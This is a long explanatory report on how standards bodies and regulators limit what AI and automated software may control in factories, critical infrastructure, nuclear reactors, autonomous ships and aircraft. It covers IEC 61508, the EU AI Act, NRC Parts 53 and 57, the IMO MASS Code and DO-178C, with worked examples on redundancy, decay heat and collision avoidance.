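IEC circulated the draft software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote that closed in May 2025. The hardware part is further along. *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, from the Albanian standards body DPS, lists 29 May 2026 as the date the final text was received or sent for formal approval. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication of the new edition in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

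TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from the Serbian standards institute ISS. If IEC publishes its third edition before Part 1 is ready, the standard will refer engineers with a class II network to requirements they cannot yet obtain.

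### Advice for industrial networks

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies from the US, Europe, Canada and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance groups uses of AI by the Purdue model, which divides a plant's computers and equipment into layers, from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5.

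| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Providing data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or production line | Detecting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Supervisory systems for the whole site | Forecasting maintenance and recommending actions to operators |
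| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving business processes and analysing plant data |

The agencies present these as examples of established and possible uses, not as a list of what they permit. They say predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5, where LLMs may work on data exported from the plant. An LLM at those levels can still cause harm, even though it is further from the machinery. The factory's scheduler, for example, might run on the business network and still send workers to the robot more often.

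The agencies worry most about AI that acts on the plant directly. They advise owners to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. If AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person can intervene. They also want owners to set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

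This advice is difficult to apply to a fast robot's emergency stop, which cannot wait for someone's approval. An owner who followed it strictly would have to leave that function to conventional equipment and use AI for slower tasks. Human intervention can also make matters worse. TR 5469 describes a hypothetical driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why an autonomous car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

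The agencies are stricter, advising that LLMs "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. In a table of risks, they warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. Their advice refers to "AI such as LLMs", so it is not entirely clear which other kinds of AI it covers. It probably does not cover all machine learning, since the agencies' own examples include small predictive models that help a local controller maintain a safe state.

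This advice restricts a particular technology in a particular function. It would still allow an LLM to summarise maintenance records. A newer model's greater general ability would not exempt it, because the agencies' objection is about reliability.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply or use AI in certain safety roles. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Examples in the Act's introductory text include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

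The Act allows high-risk systems, and its separate list of prohibited practices does not include controlling infrastructure. A supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records events and people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. The organisation that uses it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works.

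The Act classifies systems for these infrastructure uses by their function. It applies a separate capability threshold to general-purpose models, so a company that builds a water-pressure monitor from such a model may face both sets of duties.

The Act sets no limit on how often a safety component may fail, so two suppliers could both claim that their systems are appropriately accurate even if one fails ten times as often as the other. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure also generally assess their own compliance. Functional safety standards, by contrast, set a target failure rate through the SIL and, as Lundteigen explains, require an independent assessment. An AI trip for a gas network could therefore satisfy the Act and still fall far short of the requirements of IEC 61508.

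The Act does not list factories as critical infrastructure, so any high-risk rules for the welding robot's AI emergency stop would apply through the EU's product safety laws.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Separate rules cover systems already in use.

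## What may software control in a nuclear reactor?

Conventional automatic equipment already adjusts a reactor's power and shuts it down. The main US rules on who may operate a reactor's controls do not mention AI, so an owner who wants learned software to do this work must meet the requirements that apply to any equipment. Regulators rank each function by its importance to safety, ask for more evidence for the higher-ranked ones, and reserve some actions for licensed people. In 2026 the NRC relaxed several of the requirements about people, mainly for new reactors that depend less on operators.

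### How regulators rank reactor functions

The newest US ranking of equipment is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 53*, an optional set of rules for licensing commercial reactors. Its *General Provisions* define three classes. "Safety-related" equipment is what the plant relies on to meet the safety criteria for the accidents that engineers assume when they design it. The trip system would normally belong in this class. "Non-safety-related but safety-significant" equipment, which might include a backup pump, is not needed to meet those criteria, but the plant relies on it as an extra layer of defence or for another function that affects overall risk. Everything else, such as the office heating, is "non-safety-significant".

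Equipment in the first two classes needs what the NRC calls special treatment, meaning quality assurance, design criteria and management controls beyond those for ordinary commercial products. The international standard IEC 61226 similarly ranks functions from category A, which includes tripping the reactor, down to category C.

Part 53 also requires defence in depth, which means at least two independent layers of protection. The aim is that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". An owner therefore could not rely on a learned system alone, even if it had never made a mistake. The same requirement applies to conventional equipment and to people.

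### Why the highest rank calls for simple equipment

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators say in their joint paper that engineers should use technology that is as simple as the job allows, because they can then analyse the ways it might fail and leave as few unknown failures as possible. For example, a trip that compares one pressure reading with one set point might fail because the sensor sticks, the comparison goes wrong or the switch doesn't open. An engineer can list these faults and design a test for each. A neural network that combines 200 readings might fail on a combination that nobody has thought to test.

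Simple equipment still fails, so designers install several copies. Suppose a reactor has four trip channels and shuts down when any two of them call for it. The trip fails only if at least three channels fail. If each channel fails on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in 250,000. But suppose that 5 per cent of channel failures have a cause that disables all four at once, such as a wrong setting copied to every channel. The chance of losing the whole system is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, and adding a fifth identical channel would hardly reduce it.

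Separating the channels removes some shared causes of failure. If each channel has its own sensors, cables and room, a fire in one room should leave the other three working. Separation does not protect against a design mistake that all four channels share, so designers add a second system that works differently. If the second system fails on one demand in 100, for reasons unrelated to failures in the first, the chance of losing both is one in 200,000, compared with one in 2,000 for losing the first system alone.

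This problem would be particularly serious with four copies of the same neural network, because they would all make the same mistake when given the same readings, however well the owner had separated their wiring. The owner would still need a different kind of system as a backup, and if that system were good enough to provide most of the protection, the network might add little except complexity. The regulators similarly warn that AI could unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system.

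### Who may move the controls

The binding US rule for most existing reactors is section 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956), usually called Part 50. Under paragraph (i), the plant's owner must let only licensed operators and senior operators handle the controls. The exception mainly covers trainees working under a licensed operator's direction. For a reactor, "controls" means "apparatus and mechanisms, the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away.

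Paragraph (j) covers other equipment that may affect the reactor's power less directly. Staff may operate it "only with the knowledge and consent of an operator" or senior operator who is present at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed person to "be present at the controls at all times during the operation of the facility".

The rule also sets minimum numbers of staff, which do not fall if the owner installs better automation. A power station with one reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on site on every shift while the reactor is running. A station running three reactors from separate control rooms must have at least four senior operators and six operators.

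None of this prevents conventional automatic control inside the plant. A controller may move the control rods to hold the reactor at a power the operator has chosen, while the operator is at the controls and can take over. The protection system may also trip the reactor without operator action. The difficulty arises when the instruction to change power comes automatically from outside the plant.

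*Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary on the new US rules by the law firm K&L Gates, describes load following as a plant automatically changing its output to match expected demand, in response to outside instructions or signals. The firm reports that section 50.54 does not currently allow it.

Suppose a grid company's computer signals a plant to reduce output from 1,000 to 800 megawatts, and the plant does so automatically. Someone outside the plant has in effect changed the reactor's power, and no licensed operator has consented to that particular change. If the grid company telephoned instead, and the operator agreed and lowered the power, this would meet the requirements for a licensed person and for consent. The change in power is the same in both cases, and the automatic version could use very simple software. The rule therefore restricts who has authority over the reactor's power,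 and a more capable controller would not satisfy it.

### The regulators' four regions

The joint paper by the three nuclear regulators divides possible uses of AI into four regions, based on the significance of a failure and the independence of the AI, the two measures described earlier.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Role of people | What the regulators expect |
|---|---|---|---|
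| One | Minimal or none | AI informs or assists human decisions | Potentially more flexibility |
| Two | Minimal or none | AI acts with little or no human involvement | Upkeep of the model, since people have less time to respond to faults |
| Three | Could be significant | People can check the output before anyone acts on it | A robust checking process |
| Four | Could be significant | People may be unable to check the output in time | AI that works properly, or sturdier equipment that deals with its failures |

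The regulators' region three includes systems that help people design or maintain safety equipment, and their example for region four is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. The two differ largely in how much time people have to review the software's output. An engineer may have a month to check a maintenance plan for a trip system, but nobody can usefully review a trip decision that has to take effect within seconds.

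The high-consequence uses that the regulators call "very challenging to justify" fit region four best, although the regulators do not name a region. That region could also include the coolant-flow controller described earlier, which would be much easier to justify because a conventional device limits its outputs. The regulators do not claim that their diagram can be used to calculate risk.

Choosing a region can be hard, as with the turbine-maintenance program described earlier. The regulators discuss it under regions one and two because a failure seems to have little direct effect on reactor safety. They leave the plant's operator to manage the indirect risk in proportion to its size. An assessor who counted the extra reactor trips might reasonably treat the program as a region three system and check its recommendations more carefully.

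A system can also change region without a software change, for example from three to four if staff stop checking its recommendations. The regulators advise owners to plan for the monitoring that people must still do when a machine takes over a function. The owner should decide how people will notice that they need to intervene, how control will pass to the operator, and when it may return to the AI. Changes in the plant can also make the AI's training data out of date, so the AI may need maintenance more often than conventional software.

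The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and any future rules would go through each agency's usual process. If one of the three agencies accepts a particular use of AI, the others do not have to accept it. An owner with reactors in Canada and Britain might therefore have to justify the same use separately to each country's regulator.

### Load following under the new US rules

The NRC approved Part 53 on 25 March 2026. An owner who chooses it for a new commercial reactor must still keep unlicensed people away from the controls, but the rules are looser for other equipment that may affect reactor power. Part 50 requires a licensed person to know about and consent to the operation of such equipment, while section 53.740 allows it to operate while a licensed person monitors plant conditions. In the terms used earlier, the operator moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

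During load following, even this monitoring requirement does not apply. Instead, at least one of three things must be able to refuse a demand immediately if the demand could threaten safe operation or if the state of the equipment rules it out:

- an automatic protection system with stricter set points than those the safety analysis relies on
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Suppose the safety analysis for a new reactor assumes that the reactor trips at 115 per cent of full power. For load following, the owner might add a protective action at 105 per cent. If a faulty signal then called for too much power, the action at 105 per cent would come first, with the trip at 115 per cent as a backup. The owner might instead rely on a control system to block certain demands, such as any request to raise power while a coolant pump is out of service.

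Under the second option, a machine alone may decide whether to follow instructions from the grid. The rule does not specify whether that machine may use learned software. An owner who proposed learned software would still have to classify the function and show that the plant met its safety criteria. Showing this would be hard if the plant relied on the software to prevent an accident, and easier if a conventional protection system could handle every demand that the software wrongly accepted. A simple table of permitted power levels might work just as well and would be much easier to check.

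Part 53 reserves other functions for people. A licensed person with no other duties must directly supervise fuel loading, except at reactors that can refuel while running at power. In an emergency, the owner may depart from the licence if public safety immediately requires it and the licence offers no adequate alternative, but a suitably qualified person must approve the departure first.

These changes do not apply to plants licensed under Part 50. The NRC has separately proposed revising the older rules. That proposal contains 17 measures, according to Power Magazine, ranging from emergency preparedness to quality assurance.

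### Reactors that need no help from an operator

The larger change in Part 53 is a class of plant that the NRC calls a self-reliant-mitigation facility. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for it:

1. The plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
2. The risk assessment must reach the same conclusion for the events it analyses.
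3. An analysis of the plant's functions must show that none of those required for safety depends on human action.
4. No credible human error may disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure may force someone to operate them by hand.
5. The safety analysis must not identify any important human action that the plant needs for adequate defence in depth.

The criteria concern actions that the safety analysis relies on. They do not forbid an operator from helping, and a licensed person still has duties at such a plant. But the plant should reach an acceptable outcome even if that person falls asleep during one of the accidents in the analysis.

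A designer can meet the criteria partly through physics. In many reactors the chain reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter. Suppose a controller wrongly adds an amount of reactivity ρ, and each degree of warming removes an amount a. The power will rise until the warming cancels the mistake, at a temperature increase of

ΔT = ρ/a

If the mistake adds 0.1 per cent to reactivity and each degree of warming removes 0.005 per cent, the reactor settles about 20 degrees hotter. Whether this is safe depends on the reactor, and a very large or very fast addition could damage the fuel before the temperature settles. But the reactor corrects itself after any mistake within the range its designer has analysed, whether a person or a computer made it.

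Stopping the chain reaction does not remove all the heat, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. A standard approximation for this heat, t seconds after shutdown, is

P(t) ≈ 0.066 P₀ [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown and T is how long it had been running, in seconds. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 1.1 per cent of its earlier heat. For a large reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, this is about 32 megawatts, and if the cooling fails someone or something has to restore it. For a reactor of 10 megawatts it is about 0.1 megawatts, which a suitable design might be able to lose to the surrounding air without pumps. The smaller reactor would also contain roughly 300 times less radioactive material from recent operation.

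These properties, rather than a more capable controller, make it reasonable to need less from the operator. An AI system might also satisfy the criteria by doing the operator's emergency work, since the wording "without reliance upon human action" seems to allow it. The plant would then rely on the AI to meet its safety criteria, which would make the AI safety-related. The owner would have to show that it was reliable enough, with all the difficulties described earlier. Fixed protective equipment could serve the same purpose with far better evidence of reliability.

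A self-reliant plant might still be a good place to use AI for ordinary control. If the plant's physics and protection system can deal with any mistake the controller makes, the owner does not have to prove that such mistakes are rare. The worst likely results would be lost electricity, worn equipment and unnecessary trips.

### Microreactors with nobody on site

The NRC proposed another optional set of rules, Part 57, on 1 May 2026. Its page on the proposal describes a way to license microreactors and other reactors with similar risks quickly and in large numbers, with requirements in proportion to the hazard. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects licensing could take as little as 6 to 12 months, and lists support for autonomous operation among the changes.

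Part 57 is still a proposal, so it permits nothing yet. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, due 15 June 2026. Power Magazine reports that under the proposal one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Under the Part 50 minimums, three reactors with separate control rooms need ten licensed people on each shift.

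According to the magazine, the NRC could judge these reactors by a maximum hypothetical accident. The applicant analyses the worst accident that could happen, instead of working through a wide range of possible events. If pᵢ is the chance that an accident takes a particular form i, and Cᵢ is the harm it would cause, the expected harm cannot exceed the worst case:

p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … ≤ C_max, provided that the chances add up to no more than one

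For a large reactor, the consequences of the worst possible accident are intolerable, so the owner must show that the worst accidents are extremely unlikely. To do that, the owner needs a failure rate for whatever controls the reactor. For a small enough reactor, even the worst possible accident might be tolerable, and the regulator could then allow a controller whose failure rate is unknown. This argument would apply equally to an AI controller or a badly trained operator.

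It depends on the applicant having found the true worst case. In a fleet, a fault in shared software could affect every reactor at once. If 20 reactors each had an accident with tolerable consequences in the same week, the total might not be tolerable. Remote operation also needs a communication link, which could fail or give an attacker a way in.

An operator supervising 20 reactors would face a similar problem. Suppose each reactor needs attention for two hours once a month, at random times. The operator is busy for about 40 of the month's 730 hours, so only about one call in 18 arrives during another. But if a software update causes trouble at all 20 reactors together, 19 of them have to wait. The proposal is therefore safest for reactors that can wait days for help, and one person should not be responsible for 20 reactors that need an operator within minutes.

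### The dispute over looser rules

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in November 2025 that the push to supply AI data centres with nuclear power was undermining nuclear regulation. This criticism concerns how regulators license reactors, and it would matter even if no reactor ever used learned software. The case for fewer operators and simpler reviews depends on the analysis of each reactor's physics and its worst accident. If a regulator hurries that analysis, or accepts the applicant's description of the worst accident without enough checking, the case fails.

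Removing operators also carries a risk, because the five criteria for a self-reliant plant cover only the accidents that engineers have analysed. An operator can sometimes help with an event that nobody foresaw, for example by finding another source of cooling water. But an operator can also misunderstand such an event and make it worse.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposed revision of the older rules, saying the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs", as the NRC reported. The case for change is fairly strong where the old requirement is unrelated to the hazard. A reactor that remains safe with nobody present gains little from a fixed number of people per shift, and paying them could make a very small reactor impractical. Power Magazine reports that the NRC prepared for Part 57 over several years by training its staff on unfamiliar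 reactor types and learning from federal pilot projects. For Part 53, the agency responded to 915 separate public comments, according to the NRC (2026). Even after this work, whether a particular design is safe enough still depends on the review of that design.

In June 2023 the NRC also began reviewing whether its regulations and more than 500 guides could deal with AI. It published the results in October 2024 and concluded that the framework was generally sufficient, although some areas might need clarification or further guidance. One would expect this of rules based on functions, since a requirement that a trip be reliable applies to any technology. The NRC's conclusion does not mean that a learned system could meet that requirement.

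The agency's own research, as described on the same page, is mostly not about controlling reactors. Its projects include using machine learning to plan inspections and to characterise the state of a plant's cyber security. It is also working with French and German partners to study software that classifies reports of events at nuclear plants, with experts making the final judgement.

On the page, the NRC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in most places where it previously wrote "AI". The term usually means a machine far more capable than people, but the NRC applies it to ordinary programs for sorting text, and even to the subject of the 2024 joint paper, which has "artificial intelligence" in its title. The new name is not evidence that the NRC has approved more capable systems for reactors. If a future rule used the term without defining it, an owner could argue that a small neural network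 in a trip system was not super intelligence and was therefore exempt. A rule about what may trip the reactor would avoid that argument instead of depending on the term's definition.

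## What may an automated system do at the helm of a ship?

Ships have used autopilots since the 1920s, but treaties still assign the main duties on the bridge to people. Since 1 July 2026, a voluntary code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has set out how a country can approve software for some of these duties, one function at a time. Under the code, a human master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from an office ashore.

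### What the treaties expect of people

Three treaties set most of the duties on the bridge. The 1972 collision regulations, known as COLREG, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by any other suitable means, such as radar. They determine which ship must give way, but leave much to the judgement of the officer on watch, who may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The STCW convention sets the training and certificates that watchkeeping officers need. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires enough qualified crew and forbids an owner to stop the master from making a decision the master judges necessary for safety.

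An ordinary autopilot measures the difference between the ship's heading and the heading the officer has set, and moves the rudder to reduce it. More advanced versions follow a planned track. Neither kind detects other ships, so someone must still keep a lookout, an officer must still decide what to do, and the master is still responsible. Under SOLAS, the crew must also be able to switch to manual steering immediately in heavy traffic or poor visibility, with a qualified person ready to steer.

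### A voluntary code

Software that detects other ships and decides how to avoid them takes over part of the officer's work. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted as resolution MSC.595(111), covers such software on cargo ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the ships must be of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. The Code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. It applies only if the technology adds to or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, and the flag State (the country where the ship is registered) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. More automation alone, such as an ordinary autopilot, would not bring a ship under the Code.

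The Code is not binding, and most of its provisions describe what owners and flag States "should" do. The treaties still apply, so a ship that followed every provision of the Code but failed to keep a proper lookout would still breach COLREG. The Code does not specify whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing, and a voluntary code could not change the meaning of a treaty, so a court might have to decide.

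A ship with a full crew can also come under the Code. If the crew runs the engines and handles the cargo while software avoids collisions, the Code applies to the collision avoidance. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a company that certifies ships, also explains this. The adopted text divides navigation into planning the voyage, monitoring the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route, and any of these may be autonomous or remotely operated. It does not contain the four levels of autonomy that Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

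IMO describes its method as goal-based. The goal of the navigation chapter, for example, is safe navigation, so the system should have a means of complying with COLREG, and its decisions to change course or speed should be timely. The owner and the flag State have to work out how early is timely for a particular ship. The overall standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The Code cites IEC 61508 as a reference for risk assessment and software, but sets no safety integrity level or failure rate of its own.

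This standard is flexible but hard to verify. Suppose conventional ships of a certain type have one serious collision in every 200 ship-years. By the formula used earlier for failure-free tests, it would take about 600 ship-years without a serious collision, or 30 years for a fleet of 20, to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated ships were no worse. A flag State will therefore have to rely mainly on design analysis, simulation and trials.

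The approval process starts with a document that describes what the ship will do, where it will sail and which functions will be autonomous or remote. The owner then assesses the risks, divides the tasks between people and software, and agrees a test plan with the flag State. Simulation may support full-scale tests but should not replace them. During the tests, the flag State can issue a provisional certificate for a limited area and period. The record attached to the final certificate lists who or what performs each function in each phase of the voyage, and who supervises it. An owner might therefore get approval for software to avoid collisions in open water, with the crew doing so near a port.

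### One crossing encounter

Suppose a cargo ship has nobody on board and its master is at a remote operations centre ashore. The flag State has approved its software to monitor the surroundings and avoid collisions. The ship is heading north at 12 knots. The software detects another ship 4 nautical miles further north and 4 miles to the east, heading west at 12 knots. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to this one, and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest is

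t = −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|²

Here **r** is (4, 4) miles and **v** is (−12, −12) knots, so t is a third of an hour. The distance between the ships is then zero, so they will collide in 20 minutes if neither changes course or speed.

Under COLREG, when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead. The software should therefore turn right and pass behind. The table shows how close the ships would come after a 30-degree turn, ignoring the time the turn takes.

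| Time left before collision when the turn begins | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 15 minutes | 1.1 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 0.4 nautical miles |

The Code would let the software choose this turn and carry it out without asking anyone. But the master should approve the voyage plan and any modification to it, and the system should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan. A turn that begins 20 minutes before the ships would collide would take the ship about 1.6 miles off its track by the time the other ship was closest. IMO does not make clear whether such a temporary departure counts as a modification that needs approval. The owner should settle this before the voyage, because the ships get closer while the system waits for approval.

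The Code also does not list the situations in which software must hand over to a person, but it says the system should be able to detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for, perhaps because of thick fog or a failed camera. The people responsible should then have "ample time" and enough information to take control. Suppose the owner wants ships to stay at least 1 mile apart, and a remote operator needs five minutes to understand the situation. A 30-degree turn would have to begin about 14 minutes before the collision, so the software would have to call the operator at least 19 minutes before the collision. In this encounter, that is only a minute after the software first detects the other ship. If it called with eight minutes left, the operator would have to turn more sharply or slow down, with little time to check the decision.

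The operator's override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. But an override ashore is no use if the link to the ship fails. If the operator was steering remotely, nobody would be in control. If software on board was avoiding collisions, it could continue, but the master could no longer intervene. The Code calls for the owner to monitor the link and for the ship to enter a fallback state when necessary, such as slowing down, holding position or anchoring. The owner defines and assesses these states in advance. If the ship can't stay within any of them, a contingency plan should take over.

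The safest fallback depends on the traffic. Suppose the other ship had instead approached from the left, been required to give way, and turned 30 degrees to pass behind the uncrewed ship. If the uncrewed ship then lost its link and stopped 1.7 miles further on, it would lie across the other ship's new course. It would be safer for the uncrewed ship to hold its course and speed until the other ship had passed. Under COLREG, the ship with right of way should do this, at least until it becomes clear that the other is not taking appropriate action. IMO accordingly provides for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment calls for it.

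### The master and the remote centre

Under the Code, one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, although several people may take turns during a voyage. The master may work at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. A master can therefore command from ashore mainly when the ship has nobody aboard, and even two technicians on board to repair a pump would seem to need the master with them. Taken literally, this rule would also apply after an uncrewed ship rescued people from the water, but under the chapter on search and rescue, survivors are expected to communicate with the remote centre.

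Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as STCW requires for officers at sea. They may keep watch from the centre, and the flag State may treat the centre as an extension of the bridge so that the usual watchkeeping rules apply. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. DNV notes that each certificate comes from the ship's flag State, so a centre that operates ships flagged in four countries would answer to four authorities.

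The centre should be secure against intruders, show clearly where each ship is being controlled from, and prevent two places from controlling a ship at once. A failure at the centre should not leave the ship in an unsafe state. If attackers compromise the centre, the owner should have a separate way to disconnect the ship from it. The ship would then enter a fallback state or accept control from elsewhere.

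IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator or master. If an emergency alarm sounds, people dedicated to that ship, including its master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master in charge of three ships in the same foggy strait could not do this for all of them at once. The flag State can address this through the approval process, since adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions.

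### Trials with crews on board

Few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote control, though a growing number have completed trials, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). In 2022 the gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed from Texas to South Korea with a crew and a navigation system made by the South Korean company Avikus. Avikus reported that the system chose routes and speeds and controlled the steering for about half of the 20,000-kilometre voyage, and avoided other ships about 100 times. This is useful evidence that the software could handle ordinary encounters, but much weaker evidence that the ship could have managed alone, since the crew could have corrected the software's mistakes.

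The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* began service on a short coastal route in southern Norway the same year. Its owner planned to automate its navigation and remove the crew in stages, but it too started with a crew.

The industry seems to have shifted from early ideas of fully uncrewed ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones, as Kei (2026) describes in *MASS Momentum*. Kei is a vice president of ABS, which certifies ships and so has a commercial interest in the technology, but his description is consistent with the Code, which keeps a person responsible for every ship.

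### Disputes over responsibility

The role of people was one of the last parts of the Code that governments settled. In March 2025, several European countries and organisations of shipmasters and transport workers proposed a new draft of the chapter on this subject in *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (Germany and others, 2025). Marine Link reported that it was the main chapter still unfinished after IMO's next safety meeting.

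Some critics think the Code contradicts itself. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) worked from an advanced draft and asked how a function could be autonomous if people must always oversee it. The adopted text has the same tension, because it defines autonomous equipment as able to decide on actions without human intervention but calls for people to be ready to take over at all times. The two provisions are compatible if "autonomous" describes how the function normally works while people supervise it and can intervene, but they rule out a ship that nobody supervises. Friedman also asked whether a remote centre could itself run without people. Such a centre could not provide the oversight the adopted Code calls for, because the Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires a human master.

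A more practical concern is that the person in charge may be unable to exercise control. Da Luz warns in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* of a "capability gap", in which a master has responsibility but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. In the crossing encounter, a master who received the first alert with two minutes left would still be responsible for the ship but could do little to prevent a collision.

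Software that people cannot understand could create the same gap. IMO expects software to be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this might rule out using a deep neural network for collision avoidance. On da Luz's reading, people don't need to be able to reconstruct every step of the computation, as long as they can judge whether an output is reliable in the current conditions. This reading is more workable, but the master still needs some evidence of reliability besides the software's own output.

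The law of the sea also requires masters to help people in danger, and IMO decided that uncrewed ships should be able to do this too. Their rescue equipment should work without a crew. A master ashore could direct a ship towards a lifeboat, but whether exhausted survivors could climb aboard would depend on how the ship's designers had equipped it.

The Code does not settle who pays after an accident. Under the 1910 convention on collisions, which many countries apply, ships share the damages according to their fault. Suppose the software misidentifies a fishing boat and the ship hits it, although the master followed every procedure and the shipowner maintained the equipment. The boat's owner might blame the shipping company, the remote centre or the software's maker, and each might argue that it had taken reasonable care. Schuler lists liability among the questions that IMO's earlier review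 left open, along with the legal role of the master and the responsibilities of remote operators. Countries could reduce the uncertainty by making the shipowner liable for the software's errors regardless of fault, and letting the shipowner recover the money from the software's maker.

Friedman raises a related worry that a spill caused by software alone might not count as pollution under the law of the sea, which defines pollution as something that people cause. This seems unlikely, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people would have built the ship and sent it to sea.

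### The path to binding rules

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to work on a framework for an experience-building phase at its next session, MSC 112, in December 2026, and the U.S. Coast Guard expects it to finalise the framework there. During this phase, governments would submit data on how the Code works in practice and identify where it needs changes. Da Luz recommends testing poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure, instead of just counting voyages without accidents. This is sensible because a few years of safe voyages would fall far short of the 600 ship-years in the earlier example.

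IMO plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. This leaves between one and two years to gather experience before drafting begins, and DNV reports that IMO may adopt the code even if the experience-building phase is incomplete. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reports that in May 2022 IMO planned to have mandatory rules in force four years earlier, on 1 January 2028. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* shows that the committee had moved this date to 2032 by December 2024, and DNV adds that the committee may need to revisit the new date too.

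## What may machine learning control in an aircraft?

Aviation authorities have not banned machine learning from aircraft, but they want companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications that would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. The FAA, its US counterpart, has a similar plan. Neither is binding. Conventional software already does far more. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engine aircraft in a real emergency.

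### Five levels of rigour

The FAA requires more rigour for software whose failure would be more severe, and there are five grades of rigour, called design assurance levels. Engineers normally follow the standard DO-178C, which sets a number of objectives for each level. The standard is not law, but the FAA accepts it as a way to show compliance.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
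|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: death or serious injury for a small number of people | 69 |
| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margins | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The biggest step is from D to C, where engineers must start checking the internal structure of the code. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and either the wheels or the flaps are up. At level C, the tests must run every line. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. Engineers who underestimate the effect of a failure, as Boeing did with a flight-control function of the 737 MAX, will also check too little.

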